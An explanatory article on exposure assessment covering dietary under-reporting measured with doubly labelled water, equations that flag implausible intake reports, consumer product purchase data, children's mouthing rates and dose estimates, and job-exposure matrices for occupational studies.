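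Take a man whose body contains 45 liters of water, or 2,500 moles. If the heavy oxygen disappears at 12% a day and the heavy hydrogen at 10.1%, the difference is 1.9% of 2,500, or 47.5 moles of oxygen atoms a day. Each molecule of carbon dioxide carries two of them, so he breathes out 23.75 moles. At about 0.54 megajoules (MJ) per mole, he uses roughly 12.8 MJ a day, or 3,060 kilocalories. (The numbers are invented, and the sum leaves out some small corrections.)

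The energy per mole depends somewhat on the mix of fat and carbohydrate that a person burns, but a wrong guess typically changes the result by only a few percent. The method is expensive, so surveys rarely use it. Venables and colleagues had results for 770 people from the British survey, whose diaries recorded on average 27% less energy than they used. The shortfall was 11% for children aged 4 to 10 and 34% for people aged 16 to 49, and it changed little between 2008–2011 and 2013–2015.

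Timing may explain part of the gap, because the diaries covered four days, the water test covered ten, and people took the dose an average of nine days after they finished the diary. But timing seems unlikely to account for a third of an adult's food.

### An equation that flags implausible reports

Most surveys have no water measurements, so researchers predict energy use from facts that a survey already records. Bajunaid, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive equation derived from 6,497 doubly labelled water measurements*, used data from people aged 4 to 96. They fitted an equation to 5,899 of them and tested it on the other 598:

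ln(TEE) = −0.2172 + 0.4167 ln(W) + 0.006565 H − 0.02054 A + 0.0003308 A² − 0.000001852 A³ + 0.09126 ln(E) − 0.04092 S − 0.0006759 H ln(E) + 0.002018 A ln(E) − 0.00002262 A² ln(E) − 0.006947 S ln(E) + ethnicity term

TEE is total energy expenditure in megajoules a day, W is weight in kilograms, H is height in centimeters, A is age in years and E is elevation in meters. S is −1 for males and +1 for females. The ethnicity term is 0.02626 for people who describe themselves as white and has other small values for other groups.

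For a white man of 40 who weighs 80 kilograms, is 175 centimeters tall and lives at 100 meters, the terms come to:

| Part of the equation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant | −0.217 |
| Weight | +1.826 |
| Height, including its interaction with elevation | +0.604 |
| Age, including its interactions with elevation | −0.206 |
| Elevation | +0.420 |
| Sex, including its interaction with elevation | +0.073 |
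| Ethnicity | +0.026 |
| Total (before rounding) | 2.527 |

Raising e to that power gives 12.5 MJ a day, or about 2,990 kilocalories. Two more formulas give the 95% limits, the range in which a new person's true value should fall 95 times out of 100:

lower limit = 0.7466 × TEE − 1.5405 = 7.8 MJ

upper limit = 1.3395 × TEE + 2.7668 = 19.5 MJ

If this man reports less than 7.8 MJ (about 1,860 kilocalories), the researcher flags his report as implausibly low. The range of accepted reports is wide because people of the same size and age differ a lot in how much energy they use. If he really eats 12.5 MJ and leaves out a third of it, his report still passes.

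In the test group, 94.6% of the measurements fell inside the limits. The equation doesn't work for athletes or for pregnant or breastfeeding women, who use considerably more energy than it predicts. (Anyone copying it should check the constant, because a later paper misprints it as −0.2127.)

Bajunaid and colleagues then applied the limits to 12,694 people in the British survey and 5,873 in the 2017–2018 round of NHANES. They flagged 27.4% of the reports as implausible, 4,986 for being too low and 102 for being too high. Venables and colleagues found a similar figure, 27%, but theirs is the share of energy missing from the average report.

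| Group | Too low, UK | Too low, US |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 38.0% | 32.8% |
| Women | 29.7% | 28.4% |
| Boys (16 and under) | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Girls (16 and under) | 15.6% | 14.3% |

Some of these people may have been truthful. The limits would wrongly flag about 5% of reports even if everyone described their usual diet perfectly, and a person can also correctly describe an unusually light day. But if unusual days explained the low reports, there should also have been many high reports, and there were only 102. Averaging several days should also have brought more people inside the limits, and it did not.

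Bajunaid and colleagues first reported misreporting of over 50%. In an *Author Correction* (2025), they explained that they had put kilojoules into limit formulas meant for megajoules. The mistake makes the 1.5405 in the lower formula negligible, so the cut-off for the man in the example would have been 9.3 MJ instead of 7.8 MJ. Since a shift of 1.5 MJ roughly doubled the count, many people report amounts near the boundary, and any single percentage depends heavily on where researchers draw the line.

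Older methods show the same sensitivity. The 1991 Goldberg cut-off, which compares reported energy intake with 1.35 times a person's estimated resting energy use, flagged 16.7% of the same reports as too low. A method that used a much smaller set of water measurements flagged between 11% and 63%, depending on the survey group and on whether the cut-off was one or two standard deviations. Many researchers use a cruder method or none. The review *Methods Used to Support Dietary Assessment Accuracy in Young Children* found that only 19 of its studies (37%) described any way of spotting misreporting. The most common was a fixed limit, such as dropping reports below 500 or above 5,000 kilocalories a day.

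### Body weight, protein and fat

Under-reporting rises steeply with body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters), so researchers can't correct the reports by scaling them all up by the same factor. Bajunaid and colleagues found no shortfall in reported energy intake among people with a BMI of 15 to 20. At a BMI of 40, adults under-reported by about 5 MJ a day in the British survey and 4 MJ in NHANES, and children by about 9 MJ and 8 MJ.

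Larger people need more food, so if everyone left out a fifth of what they ate, the gap in megajoules would be larger for larger people. That can't be the whole explanation, because Venables and colleagues found that reported energy as a share of energy used also falls as BMI rises.

Underreporting misled obesity researchers for decades. They believed that people with obesity ate very little, and concluded that a defect made them burn too little energy. When researchers measured these people's energy use, it was not low.

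In the surveys, reports for the youngest children, which adults mostly gave, were close to the expected intake. Reports became less accurate as children began to answer for themselves, and reached adult levels of error by age 16.

People also leave out some foods more than others. In both surveys, reported energy fell short of the expected total by about another 200 kilojoules a day for each extra percentage point that came from protein. Reports with a larger share of fat were closer to the expected total. The most likely explanation is that people who under-report leave out fatty foods but still report high-protein ones such as chicken breast.

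Selective underreporting by heavier people can create a false link between diet and weight. Two men might both eat 12 MJ a day, 2 MJ of it protein (17%). One reports everything. The other, who is heavier, leaves out 3 MJ of chips, cake and beer that contain 0.2 MJ of protein, so his reported diet is 1.8 MJ of protein out of 9 MJ, or 20%. A researcher who compares the two reports will see a higher share of protein in the heavier man's diet, although both men eat the same share.

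In the British data, each extra percentage point of protein in the reported diet was associated with a BMI 0.42 units higher. This fell to 0.33 after Bajunaid and colleagues removed the implausible reports. The association between fat and BMI changed from slightly negative to slightly positive. Screening only halved the association between reported protein and the energy missing from the reports, so the remaining reports were still biased.

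### Why people shade the truth

Researchers usually start with two motives for misreporting. In *Learn More about Social Desirability*, the US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program distinguishes social desirability, the tendency to avoid criticism and appear to follow social norms, from social approval, the wish for a positive response. Both could lead people to report more "good" foods and fewer "bad" ones. Psychologists measure social desirability with questionnaires such as the 33-item Marlowe–Crowne scale.

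*Personality characteristics as predictors of underreporting of energy intake on 24-hour dietary recall interviews* (Novotny, Rumpler and colleagues, 2003) compared the recalls of 98 people with their measured energy needs. Among the women, each additional point on a social desirability scale was associated with reporting 26 fewer kilocalories a day. People who had tried to lose weight in the past year under-reported by 398 kilocalories a day, and the women among them by nearly 500.

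Correlations like these can't show how the same person would answer a different questioner. In *Effects of social approval bias on self-reported fruit and vegetable consumption*, Miller, Abdel-Maksoud and colleagues (2008) tested this with a randomized trial of 163 women in Colorado who had agreed to a telephone interview about food and health. Half then received a plain letter describing a general nutrition survey. The other half received a colorful letter describing a study of fruit and vegetables, with a few sentences on their benefits, a sticker and a refrigerator magnet. The interviewers did not know who had received which letter.

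The women who received the colorful letter reported eating 5.2 servings of fruit and vegetables a day on a frequency questionnaire, compared with 3.7 in the other group. On a short recall of the previous day, 61% of them reported eating fruit or vegetables on three or more occasions, compared with 32% of the other group. The two groups gave similar answers about milk and sweet baked goods, which the letter didn't mention.

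Some of the women may really have eaten more fruit that week, but one letter seems unlikely to have added a serving and a half a day. More of the women with the colorful letter had college degrees, but adjusting for education hardly changed the difference. In an exposure assessment, if the residues per serving were the same, the letter would have raised estimated pesticide intake from these foods by 40%, whereas most under-reporting lowers estimates of intake.

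### Traits are poor predictors

*Identification of psychological correlates of dietary misreporting under laboratory and free-living environments* (Hopkins, Michalowska and colleagues, 2020) was the most careful test of the psychological explanation, and its result was disappointing. It used two studies in which volunteers lived in a residential unit in Aberdeen, 59 for two weeks and 182 for a few days. Staff stocked each volunteer's private kitchen with the foods that person normally ate. Every morning, before the volunteers woke up, researchers weighed the remaining food and went through the bins. The volunteers believed the study was about diet and lifestyle.

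In the two-week study, the researchers could separate eating less from under-recording, which a survey mixes together. The volunteers ate 10.9 MJ on days when they knew they had to record their food, against 11.6 MJ on other days, and they wrote down about 0.6 MJ less than they ate. So about half of the shortfall in these weighed diaries arose because the volunteers ate less when they were recording. Recalls were worse than diaries, at 1.2 MJ below the amount eaten.

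The volunteers also took tests of intelligence, personality, mood, body image, eating habits and social desirability. Few of these scores were related to misreporting, and most of the relationships found in one study or with one instrument did not appear in the next. Those that were found typically explained less than 5% of the variation. When the researchers pooled the studies and put all the promising predictors into one model, only sex or body fat still predicted misreporting, depending on the instrument.

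Hopkins and colleagues weighed the food and corrected for testing many traits at once, so their result is stronger evidence than the correlations from 98 people. But their volunteers all had a BMI between 19 and 30, which leaves out the people who misreport most.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In *The Impact of Weight Bias and Stigma on the 24 h Dietary Recall Process*, Howes, Parker and colleagues (2024) gave the Marlowe–Crowne scale to 39 adults with a BMI of 25 or more, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points. If Novotny and colleagues used a similar scale, then at 26 kilocalories a point the trait would typically account for a difference between women of about 136 kilocalories, or 0.57 MJ. In Aberdeen, the errors in recalls had a standard deviation of 2.3 MJ, so a trait with that much influence would explain only about 6% of the variation in them.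 A wish to look good could therefore affect a survey's averages and still be a poor guide to whether a particular woman's report is accurate.

Howes and colleagues found that weight stigma scores did not predict accuracy, but their sample was small and nearly everyone in it had reported plausibly. They also interviewed participants, some of whom weighed their wish to make a good impression against their wish to give accurate data. A woman of 52 described herself as a people pleaser and disliked having to report carrot cake three nights in a row. A woman of 47 said she had to "be brave to make the study accurate". Many wrote down what they had eaten before the calls because they wanted the researchers to have good data.

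Explanations for under-reporting are unsettled, and studies disagree even about which sex does it more. Murakami and Livingstone, using older cut-offs, found more under-reporters among American women than men. Bajunaid and colleagues found more among men, as did Hopkins and colleagues. Women's worries about weight can't easily explain the results of these last two studies.

### People on diets

If people misreport to match how they think they ought to eat, people on a diet should do it more. Storz and Ronco (2025), in *Energy Underreporting in Low-Calorie and Carbohydrate-Restrictive Diets*, applied the new equation to 18,150 adults from NHANES. They classified 22.9% of people on no special diet as under-reporters, compared with 38.8% of those on a low-calorie diet and 43.8% of those on a low-carbohydrate diet.

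People who are really eating less to lose weight will also fall below the limit. To check for this, Storz and Ronco repeated the analysis with people who had not tried to lose weight in the past year, and again with people whose weight had been stable, and found similar results. Only 197 people were on a low-carbohydrate diet, and the true figure for them could plausibly be from 33% to 55%. These dieters were also heavier, with an average BMI of about 32 compared with 29. The main analysis adjusted for age, sex, education and income but not BMI, so part of the difference may come from weight.

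People may misdescribe the type of diet they follow as well as the amounts they eat. Of the 197 people who said they were on a low-carbohydrate diet, 68 reported getting more than 46% of their energy from carbohydrate, above the usual limit for such a diet. They may have cut down from a higher level, or they may not have been following the diet they named.

### Should anyone use these data?

Some researchers think studies should not rely on self-reported diet data. In a 2017 editorial quoted by Storz and Ronco, Edward Archer called the NHANES dietary data "inadmissible as scientific evidence", and other critics have asked journals to stop publishing studies that depend on people's own estimates of what they eat. Hopkins and colleagues note that critics have called the methods "useless" for studying diet and health, and that others have rebutted this.

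Bajunaid and colleagues tested whether errors in total reported intake distort the reported proportions of a diet, and their results for protein and fat suggest that they do. Defenders of diet surveys say that a wrong total need not have this effect, and that researchers designed the surveys to find out which kinds of food people eat.

In *Authors' reply*, a letter in *The Lancet* about ultra-processed foods, researchers offer another defense. They concede that the dietary instruments were not designed to capture those foods, but argue that the errors are probably unrelated to who becomes ill. Such errors would blur real differences and make harmful foods look less harmful than they are. However, heavier people under-report more, and excess weight raises the risk of diabetes and heart disease, so the errors may well be related to who develops those illnesses.

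Venables and colleagues defend the British survey's data as valuable and point out that an error in total energy does not reveal the error for a particular food or nutrient. This is correct, but it supports neither the survey's defenders nor its critics, since that error could be zero or very large. They say there is no obvious way to tell which parts of the diet people misreport, so the survey publishes its nutrient figures unadjusted.

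Diet survey data are probably good enough for estimating contaminant intake from foods that few people have a reason to hide or exaggerate eating. Reports about rice are likely to be more accurate than reports about beer, or about broccoli in a survey on healthy eating. Blood and urine tests can check some of these reports, as they do for smoking, but the assessor has to decide which foods to check by guessing which ones people are embarrassed about eating or not eating.

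### What a correction has to know

A researcher with flagged reports can delete them, run the analysis with and without them, or try to correct them. Deleting them is simple, but it removes more than a quarter of the sample, and the people removed are heavier than those who remain. Flagging reports takes little knowledge of behavior. The screening equation uses weight, height, age, sex, ethnicity and elevation, and it reflects the average activity of the people whose doubly labeled water measurements were used to derive it. An AI could use the equation to flag the man who reports 7 MJ without knowing that embarrassment can affect what people report.

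To correct diet reports, a researcher needs some theory of which foods people like to admit to eating. Suppose the researcher adds 26 kilocalories a day for each point on the social desirability scale, because people with high scores report eating less. Those calories have to be assigned to particular foods. Spreading them evenly over everything a woman reported adds salad as well as cake, which raises her estimated pesticide intake when it perhaps should fall.

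The theory that people lean toward what the questioner seems to approve of would also help when the circumstances change. Miller and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which students who had read a short message about fat and health reported eating less fat. In their own trial, a message about fruit led women to report eating more fruit. A statistical correction fitted to the fruit trial would have no term for fat. Someone who accepts the theory would expect both results, and could guess how a letter about salt would change people's answers.

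An AI could find these patterns in public data on its own. NHANES records what people say they ate, what they weigh and whether they are trying to lose weight, and the energy equation makes it easy to see that dieters' reported intake falls short of their estimated needs. The AI could not tell why from these data alone, because forgetting foods, eating less for the interview and deliberately leaving foods out can all produce the same low number. To distinguish these explanations, it would need experiments like the one in Aberdeen, or a general understanding of how people behave when they expect to be judged. That understanding would also help it predict what people will tell a doctor or a tax inspector.

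## How people use household products and how small children mouth things

Exposure assessors need to know how much of each household product people use and how often small children put things in their mouths, because products bring chemicals into the home and children swallow some of the residue on their hands and toys. Few people could say how many grams of shampoo they use, and a one-year-old can't report how often her fingers were in her mouth. Much of the evidence therefore comes from bar codes and video, which don't depend on anyone's memory.

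### What a model needs to know about a product

A model of product use needs to include what share of people use the product, how often they use it, how much they use each time, and for how long. It also needs the mass fraction, the grams of a chemical in each gram of product. In an invented example, a body lotion is 0.3% preservative. A woman who applies 8 grams every day gets 24 milligrams of preservative on her skin daily, while a woman who applies 4 grams twice a week averages 3.4 milligrams a day. Duration matters because lotion stays on the skin for hours, whereas shampoo is washed off within minutes.

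*Exposure Prioritization (Ex Priori)* describes an EPA tool that combines such numbers to estimate how much of each ingredient ends up in the air, in floor dust and on skin. It ranks 1,108 chemicals in 228 product categories. It uses single values, which is enough to help EPA decide which chemicals to study first.

The data on habits are patchy. According to *Exploring Global Exposure Factors Resources for Use in Consumer Exposure Assessments*, several of the most comprehensive surveys of product use date from 1987 and cover a narrow range of products, such as cleaners, solvents and paints. The surveys from 2005 to 2013 are often smaller.

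Phones make it easier to collect this information soon after the event. In *Associations Between Daily-Use Products and Urinary Biomarkers of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals*, adults used an app to report the products they had used the day before they gave a urine sample, and the researchers looked up the ingredients on the product labels. Participants also logged food and drink, but the researchers dropped those entries because people reported them inconsistently.

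### Product use categories

EPA has collected this scattered evidence in one place. For *Updated consumer product use patterns for model parameterization*, its staff reviewed 122 public documents, including journal articles and government reports. For each one, they recorded the type of product, its form (such as spray or liquid), which quantities the document gives, the people and region it covers, and the type of study.

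A "product use category" is a standard label for what a product is for. In *The Chemical and Products Database*, Dionisio, Phillips and colleagues (2018) assigned one to each of more than 15,000 products whose ingredients EPA had collected. EPA uses the same categories in ChemExpo, a newer public tool for searching these data (EPA, *ChemExpo Data Overview*).

The categories let a modeler combine surveys of product use with ingredient lists. A survey may show how often people clean their ovens without naming any brands, and an ingredient list doesn't show how people use the product. If both are labeled as oven cleaner, the modeler can apply the survey results to every brand in the category. This assumes that people use all the brands in the same way and for their intended purpose, so it misses people who wash the dog with dish soap. Data on accidents and deliberate misuse come mostly from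 poison centers.

### What a shopping record gives away

Shopping records show which products enter the same home. The market research company Nielsen gave EPA purchase records for 2012 from about 60,000 American households that scanned the bar codes of what they bought. The records covered about 4.6 million purchases and listed each household's income, race, education, metropolitan area, and the ages of any children.

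*Data Mining Approaches for Assessing Chemical Coexposures Using Consumer Product Purchase Data* uses the purchase records to find which types of products people buy together. The patterns for cosmetics matched those in earlier surveys of cosmetic use, which suggests that purchases are a reasonable guide to use. Households bought a wider variety of cosmetics as their children reached their teens.

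The next step was to replace the products with their ingredients. Stanfield and Isaacs (2021), in *Mining Potential Chemical Co-exposures from Consumer Product Purchasing and Ingredient Data*, describe how EPA did this:

1. The researchers matched bar codes to ingredient data. They accepted near matches in which only the last few digits differed, since these are probably the same brand in another scent or size.
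2. They pooled everything a household bought in one month into a single list of chemicals. This gave 539,857 lists from 53,525 households.
3. A program counted which sets of chemicals appeared together in many lists. A set that appears in 30 of 1,000 lists has a prevalence of 3%.
4. They ranked the sets by prevalence for all households, then for each group of households, and compared the rankings.

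The counting in step 3 is feasible because a set of chemicals can't be more common than any pair within it, so the program can skip every larger set that contains a rare pair. Without this shortcut, there would be too many sets to manage. EPA (2021) points out that even 20 chemicals can form over a million combinations.

Stanfield and Isaacs examined 65 chemicals that may interfere with hormones. Two preservatives common in baby wipes and bubble bath ranked two or three places higher in households with children than in households overall. A group of disinfectant ingredients ranked higher in homes with children under six. Two fragrance chemicals, one of them found mainly in air fresheners, ranked six places higher in African American households. Stanfield and Isaacs suggest that these differences may come from products designed for particular groups, from brand or regional preferences, or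 from the wider range of products that families with several children need, but the purchases alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

EPA already knew which households had children and asked what they bought, but anyone with the data could use a household's purchases to estimate whether it has children, even if nobody reported them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 households have a small child. In a given month, 60 of those 100 buy baby wipes, and so do 45 of the other 900. A household that buys wipes then has a 57% chance of having a small child. If 30% of the wipe buyers with a small child also buy bubble bath, but only 3% of the other wipe buyers do, a household that buys both has a 93% chance of having a small child.

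The purchase record is less informative about exposure because it does not show who used a product, how much they used, or whether anyone used it. Pooling purchases by month assumes that people use products around the time they buy them, but a bottle of bleach can last a year. The researchers could match only about half of the purchases to ingredients.

Retailers' records could cover much more than a year. *Assessing household lifestyle exposures from consumer purchases, the My Purchases cohort* proposes that large groups of volunteers agree to have their purchase data transferred continuously and linked to their health records. The data could show the order in which a household's purchases change as well as its general buying patterns. For example, a family might move from newborn diapers to school shoes, or a household might stop buying alcohol one spring, though the purchase data would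 not show why it stopped.

### Counting contacts with the mouth

Baby wipes leave residue on children who are too young to describe what they do afterward, and parents' reports aren't very reliable either. The mouthing chapter of EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) covers a New Jersey study that compared parents' answers with video. Children whose parents said they "almost never" put their hands in their mouths did so somewhat less often on video than children whose parents said "sometimes". Parents' answers about how often their children mouthed objects had little relation to the behavior on video.

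Researchers study mouthing by watching children, either live or on video. In *Hand- and Object-Mouthing of Rural Bangladeshi Children 3–18 Months Old* (Kwong, Ercumen and colleagues, 2016), field staff spent five hours in each child's home and used a tablet to record every contact with the mouth. They had practiced on video clips for a week. When two or three of them watched the same child, their totals differed by an average of 2.8%. They did not record how long each contact lasted or, when a child was handling several things, the order in which those things reached the mouth.

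Video preserves the order of a child's contacts with objects. For *Videography of pathways for enteric pathogen exposure among children*, Taruc, Barker and colleagues (2026) filmed 192 children under five in poor urban settlements in Fiji and Indonesia, for about four hours each on average. One fieldworker held the camera, usually two to four meters away, and tried to keep the child's face and both hands in view. Coders replayed the film and recorded what they saw on a tablet with buttons for 35 objects, eight places and six circumstances, such as eating or being near animals. When the child's mouth touched something, the coder pressed the button for that object, and when the contact ended, the button for "Nothing". The software turned this into a second-by-second record.

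Coders still had to make judgments. They could record only one object at a time, so if a child mouthed a toy and a muddy leaf together, the coder chose the leaf because it was more likely to carry germs. Two people independently coded about 15% of the clips, and coders whose agreement fell below a set level had to retrain.

A problem with both methods is that children may notice they are being watched. According to EPA, some play-act for the camera or become anxious, but they tend to ignore it after a while. In Fiji, some caregivers and fieldworkers reported that children were quieter or more talkative than usual during the first hour of filming.

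### Rates by age and place

Most such studies are small, so EPA relies on two analyses that pooled them. *A meta-analysis of children's hand-to-mouth frequency data for estimating nondietary ingestion exposure* (Xue, Zartarian and colleagues, 2007) combined nine studies with 429 children and more than 2,000 hours of observation. *A meta-analysis of children's object-to-mouth frequency data* (2010) covers seven studies, 438 participants and about 1,500 hours. It reports 2 to 32 contacts an hour indoors and averages of 1 to 9 outdoors.

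EPA's recommended values, in contacts per hour, come from these two analyses:

| Age | Hand, indoors (average) | Hand, indoors (95th percentile) | Hand, outdoors (average) | Object, indoors (average) | Object, outdoors (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to under 6 months | 28 | 65 | no data | 11 | no data |
| 6 to under 12 months | 19 | 52 | 15 | 20 | no data |
| 1 year | 20 | 63 | 14 | 14 | 8.8 |
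| 2 years | 13 | 37 | 5 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 to 5 years | 15 | 54 | 9 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 6 to 10 years | 7 | 21 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Mouthing rates fall with age, though not smoothly, and are higher indoors. Xue and colleagues found no important difference between boys and girls. They attribute about 60% of the variation in hand-mouthing to differences between children and about 30% to variation within the same child. This corresponds to a D statistic of about 0.67, compared with 0.19 for time outdoors in the time-activity diaries. A child who mouths a lot seems to do so consistently, although EPA notes that the studies did not follow children over longer periods.

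Children who often mouth their hands indoors tend to do it outdoors too, and the same is true of mouthing objects. But children who mouth objects a lot do not necessarily mouth their hands a lot, so a modeler who assumed the two habits go together would overestimate the highest doses.

EPA rates its confidence in all these numbers as low because the samples were very small, the observation periods were very short, and the size of the bias is unknown.

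### From contacts to a dose

EPA's pesticide office has standard methods for estimating how much residue toddlers swallow after playing on a treated lawn or with a contaminated toy. In its simplest form, the calculation for hands adds transfer and body weight to the toddler example in the first section:

dose = residue on the hand × area mouthed × transfer × contacts per hour × hours ÷ body weight

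Transfer is the fraction of the residue that comes off in the mouth at each contact. For example, a one-year-old who weighs 11.4 kilograms has 0.0001 milligrams of pesticide on each square centimeter of hand. The child mouths 10 square centimeters at a time for two hours, and half the residue comes off at each contact. These numbers are invented, except for the weight and the contact rates. At 20 contacts an hour, about the average for that age indoors, the child swallows 0.02 milligrams, or 1.75 micrograms per kilogram. At 60 contacts an hour, close to the 95th percentile, the dose is three times as high, at 5.26 micrograms per kilogram.

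The trouble is that the patch of hand holds only 0.001 milligrams to begin with. Half comes off at the first contact, a quarter at the second and an eighth at the third, and soon there is almost nothing left. The child can swallow 0.02 milligrams only if the hand picks up fresh residue before every contact. If it does so less often, *n* contacts in a row remove a fraction 1 − 0.5ⁿ of what is there, and the dose depends on how often the hand returns to the floor or the grass:

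| The hand picks up a full load of residue | Dose at 20 contacts an hour (µg/kg) | Dose at 60 contacts an hour (µg/kg) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every contact | 1.75 | 5.26 | 3.0 |
| Every 3 minutes | 1.75 | 3.07 | 1.75 |
| Every 15 minutes | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.03 |

In the last row, the child who mouths three times as often gets only 3% more pesticide, because both children have licked the patch nearly clean before it touches the floor again. An assessor who had perfect mouthing data but assumed that the hand was always freshly contaminated could therefore overestimate the dose by a factor of 2.6 at 20 contacts an hour and 7.5 at 60.

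Of the four kinds of behavioral knowledge, 20 contacts an hour is a rate, and a table that breaks it down by age and place describes a pattern. The dose also depends on the sequence in which a child touches the floor, the mouth and perhaps soap, which second-by-second video coding can capture and an hourly average can't. None of these data include the reasons infants mouth things. EPA mentions that they suck things to explore, to comfort themselves when tired or upset, and to soothe sore gums. A model based only on the rates would not predict that a teething baby mouths things more than usual.

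### Children in Bangladesh, Fiji and Indonesia

Nearly all the studies behind EPA's values took place in the United States, and children elsewhere can differ. Kwong and colleagues watched 148 children in rural Bangladesh, where 85% of the homes had dirt floors. Their median rates of mouthing hands and objects would both fall between the 73rd and 95th percentiles among American children. The Bangladeshi children mouthed their hands about as often outdoors as indoors. Kwong and colleagues point out that indoors and outdoors are less distinct there, with bare ground in the yard, earth floors inside and animals wandering through open doors.

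Taruc and colleagues found that children in Fiji and Indonesia had nearly the same rate of mouth contacts, a median of about 68 an hour for all objects, including food. But the typical Indonesian child spent 26 minutes of each filmed hour outdoors, compared with 8 for the typical Fijian child. Fieldworkers thought this was partly because caregivers in the Indonesian settlements gathered in shared outdoor spaces. In each country, more than half of the children mouthed at least one item listed as high-risk, such as soil, floors, plants or animals.

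The hand-mouthing rates look as if they can be compared directly, but the studies counted different things:

| Children | Hand contacts counted | Median per hour |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 6 to 12 months, indoors | The child's own hand; the largest study left out meals | 14 |
| Bangladesh, 6 to 12 months | The child's own hand and other people's, including meals | 34 |
| Fiji, under 5 years | The child's own hand or skin | 20 |
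| Indonesia, under 5 years | The child's own hand or skin | 18 |

Many people in Bangladesh eat with their fingers, and mothers feed babies by hand, so including meals adds many contacts. It makes sense to include them when estimating how much dirt a child swallows. But we can't tell from the figures how much of the gap between 14 and 34 comes from behavior and how much from the way contacts were counted.

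Pacifiers are another possible explanation. American babies often use them, which may keep their fingers out of their mouths, while Bangladeshi babies typically do not. But the evidence is weak. In unpublished data from Taiwan that Kwong and colleagues cite, children who used pacifiers mouthed other objects about as often as children who did not.

Mouthing rates also feed into estimates of how much soil children swallow. *Soil ingestion among young children in rural Bangladesh* models each route separately and estimates typical amounts of 162 milligrams a day at 3 to 5 months and 234 at 12 to 23 months. If the soil contained 100 milligrams of lead per kilogram (an invented figure), the older children would swallow about 23 micrograms of lead a day. Depending on age, 46% to 78% of the soil came from the children's own hands outside meals. Between 6 and 23 months, eating soil directly added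 nearly as much. A wash basin would help only with the soil from hands.

### Definitions, old habits and borrowed numbers

Definitions are an even bigger problem for objects than for hands. The object-to-mouth analysis found statistical differences among its studies, possibly because they defined object mouthing differently. For American babies aged 6 to 12 months indoors, a study of 82 children found an average of 20.3 contacts an hour, one of 11 children found 43.9, and one of 9 found 72.3. The pooled average is also 20.3, from 82 children, so it seems to come from the largest study alone. For *Development of General Exposure Factors for Risk Assessment in Korean Children*, researchers filmed 147 children at daycare and at home but excluded pacifiers, although a pacifier may be the object a baby sucks most.

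EPA does not expect the age of the mouthing data to matter, and children's urge to chew things probably has not changed much since the 1990s. But the objects within their reach have changed, and the palette that Taruc and colleagues used has a category for phones and tablets. Data on product use go out of date much faster. The Nielsen purchase data come from 2012, before the COVID-19 pandemic led many people to buy more disinfectant and hand sanitizer.

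The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries, compares national figures for children in a free spreadsheet. It started with a Korean comparison from 2019 and added the answers to a 2023 survey of member countries (OECD, 2026). The spreadsheet covers body size, breathing, the time children spend in different places, mouthing, soil and dust, and the use of products such as shampoo, wet wipes and modeling clay. It leaves out factors developed specifically for pesticides.

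The OECD worked from published summaries and could not regroup the raw data, so figures from different countries are not always directly comparable. The average weight is 12.6 kilograms for Korean boys aged one to two and 10.3 kilograms for Japanese boys aged one, but much of that difference must come from the age bands. Matching figures can also mislead, because the five Nordic countries use American body weights, including the 11.4 kilograms in the dose example. A match between Sweden and the United States is therefore the same measurement listed twice.

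The OECD hopes that countries without data of their own will use the database. Using another country's body weights is fairly safe, but using its behavior data is riskier. An assessor in rural Bangladesh who used the American median for hand-mouthing at 6 to 12 months would be assuming less than half the frequency that Kwong and colleagues counted, and would first have to decide whether eating a meal with the fingers counts as hand-mouthing.

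## Job titles as a stand-in for what workers do

Researchers usually study diseases caused by work long after the exposure, when they can no longer observe it. A cancer that appears in 2026 may come from dust that someone breathed in the 1980s. The factory may have closed, and the worker may never have known what was in the air. Often the only record left is a list of the worker's jobs. Epidemiologists estimate exposures from such lists with a job-exposure matrix, a table that assigns an exposure to each job title, often by period.

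### From a job history to an exposure

Researchers usually apply a matrix in four steps.

1. They ask each participant to describe every job they have held, with dates, or take the jobs from a national register.
2. A coder gives each job a number from a standard list, such as the International Standard Classification of Occupations.
3. A computer looks up the cell of the table for that code and period.
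4. It multiplies the level in the cell by the number of years and adds up the results.

For a man who worked in a foundry and then drove a bus, the sum might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Years | Job | Dust level in the matrix (mg/m³) | Years × level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1979 | Foundry molder | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 1980–1989 | Foundry molder | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 1990–2009 | Bus driver | 0 | 0 |

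His cumulative exposure is 2.8 milligram-years per cubic meter. Everyone with the same job history gets 2.8, including those who always wore a mask and those who never did.

The exposure levels in a job-exposure matrix can come from measurements. Atlas of Science's *Estimating occupational exposures in large general populations made easier* describes a matrix for five lung carcinogens, including silica and asbestos. Its developers pooled decades of workplace monitoring from Europe and Canada and fitted a statistical model that gives a level for each combination of year, job title and region.

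Where there are few measurements, experts have to judge workers' exposure. *Benzene exposure and risk of lung cancer* used a matrix for Norwegian offshore oil workers in which industrial hygienists, specialists in workplace hazards, rated the likelihood of exposure in 27 job categories for each decade from 1970 to 1999. The ratings ran from 0 (unlikely) to 3 (probable, and among the highest). In 2011, hygienists refined the benzene and asbestos ratings by assessing tasks instead of whole jobs, and the differences between jobs became clearer.

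Workers themselves are another source of exposure data. *The CONSTANCES Job Exposure Matrix Based on Self-Reported Exposure*, by Evanoff, Yung and colleagues, used answers from 35,526 people in a large French health study. Participants answered 27 questions about how long they spent each day on things like standing, kneeling or lifting, and the researchers averaged the answers within 407 job codes. They required at least ten answers for each code and merged small occupations with similar ones to reach that number.

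### Software that codes job descriptions

Coding jobs is slow because people describe their work in their own words. An expert can typically code only about 2,700 descriptions a month, according to *OPERAS decision support system versus manual job coding* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2025). The OPERAS program reads a description and suggests three codes, each with an estimated chance of being correct. The coder picks one or rejects all three.

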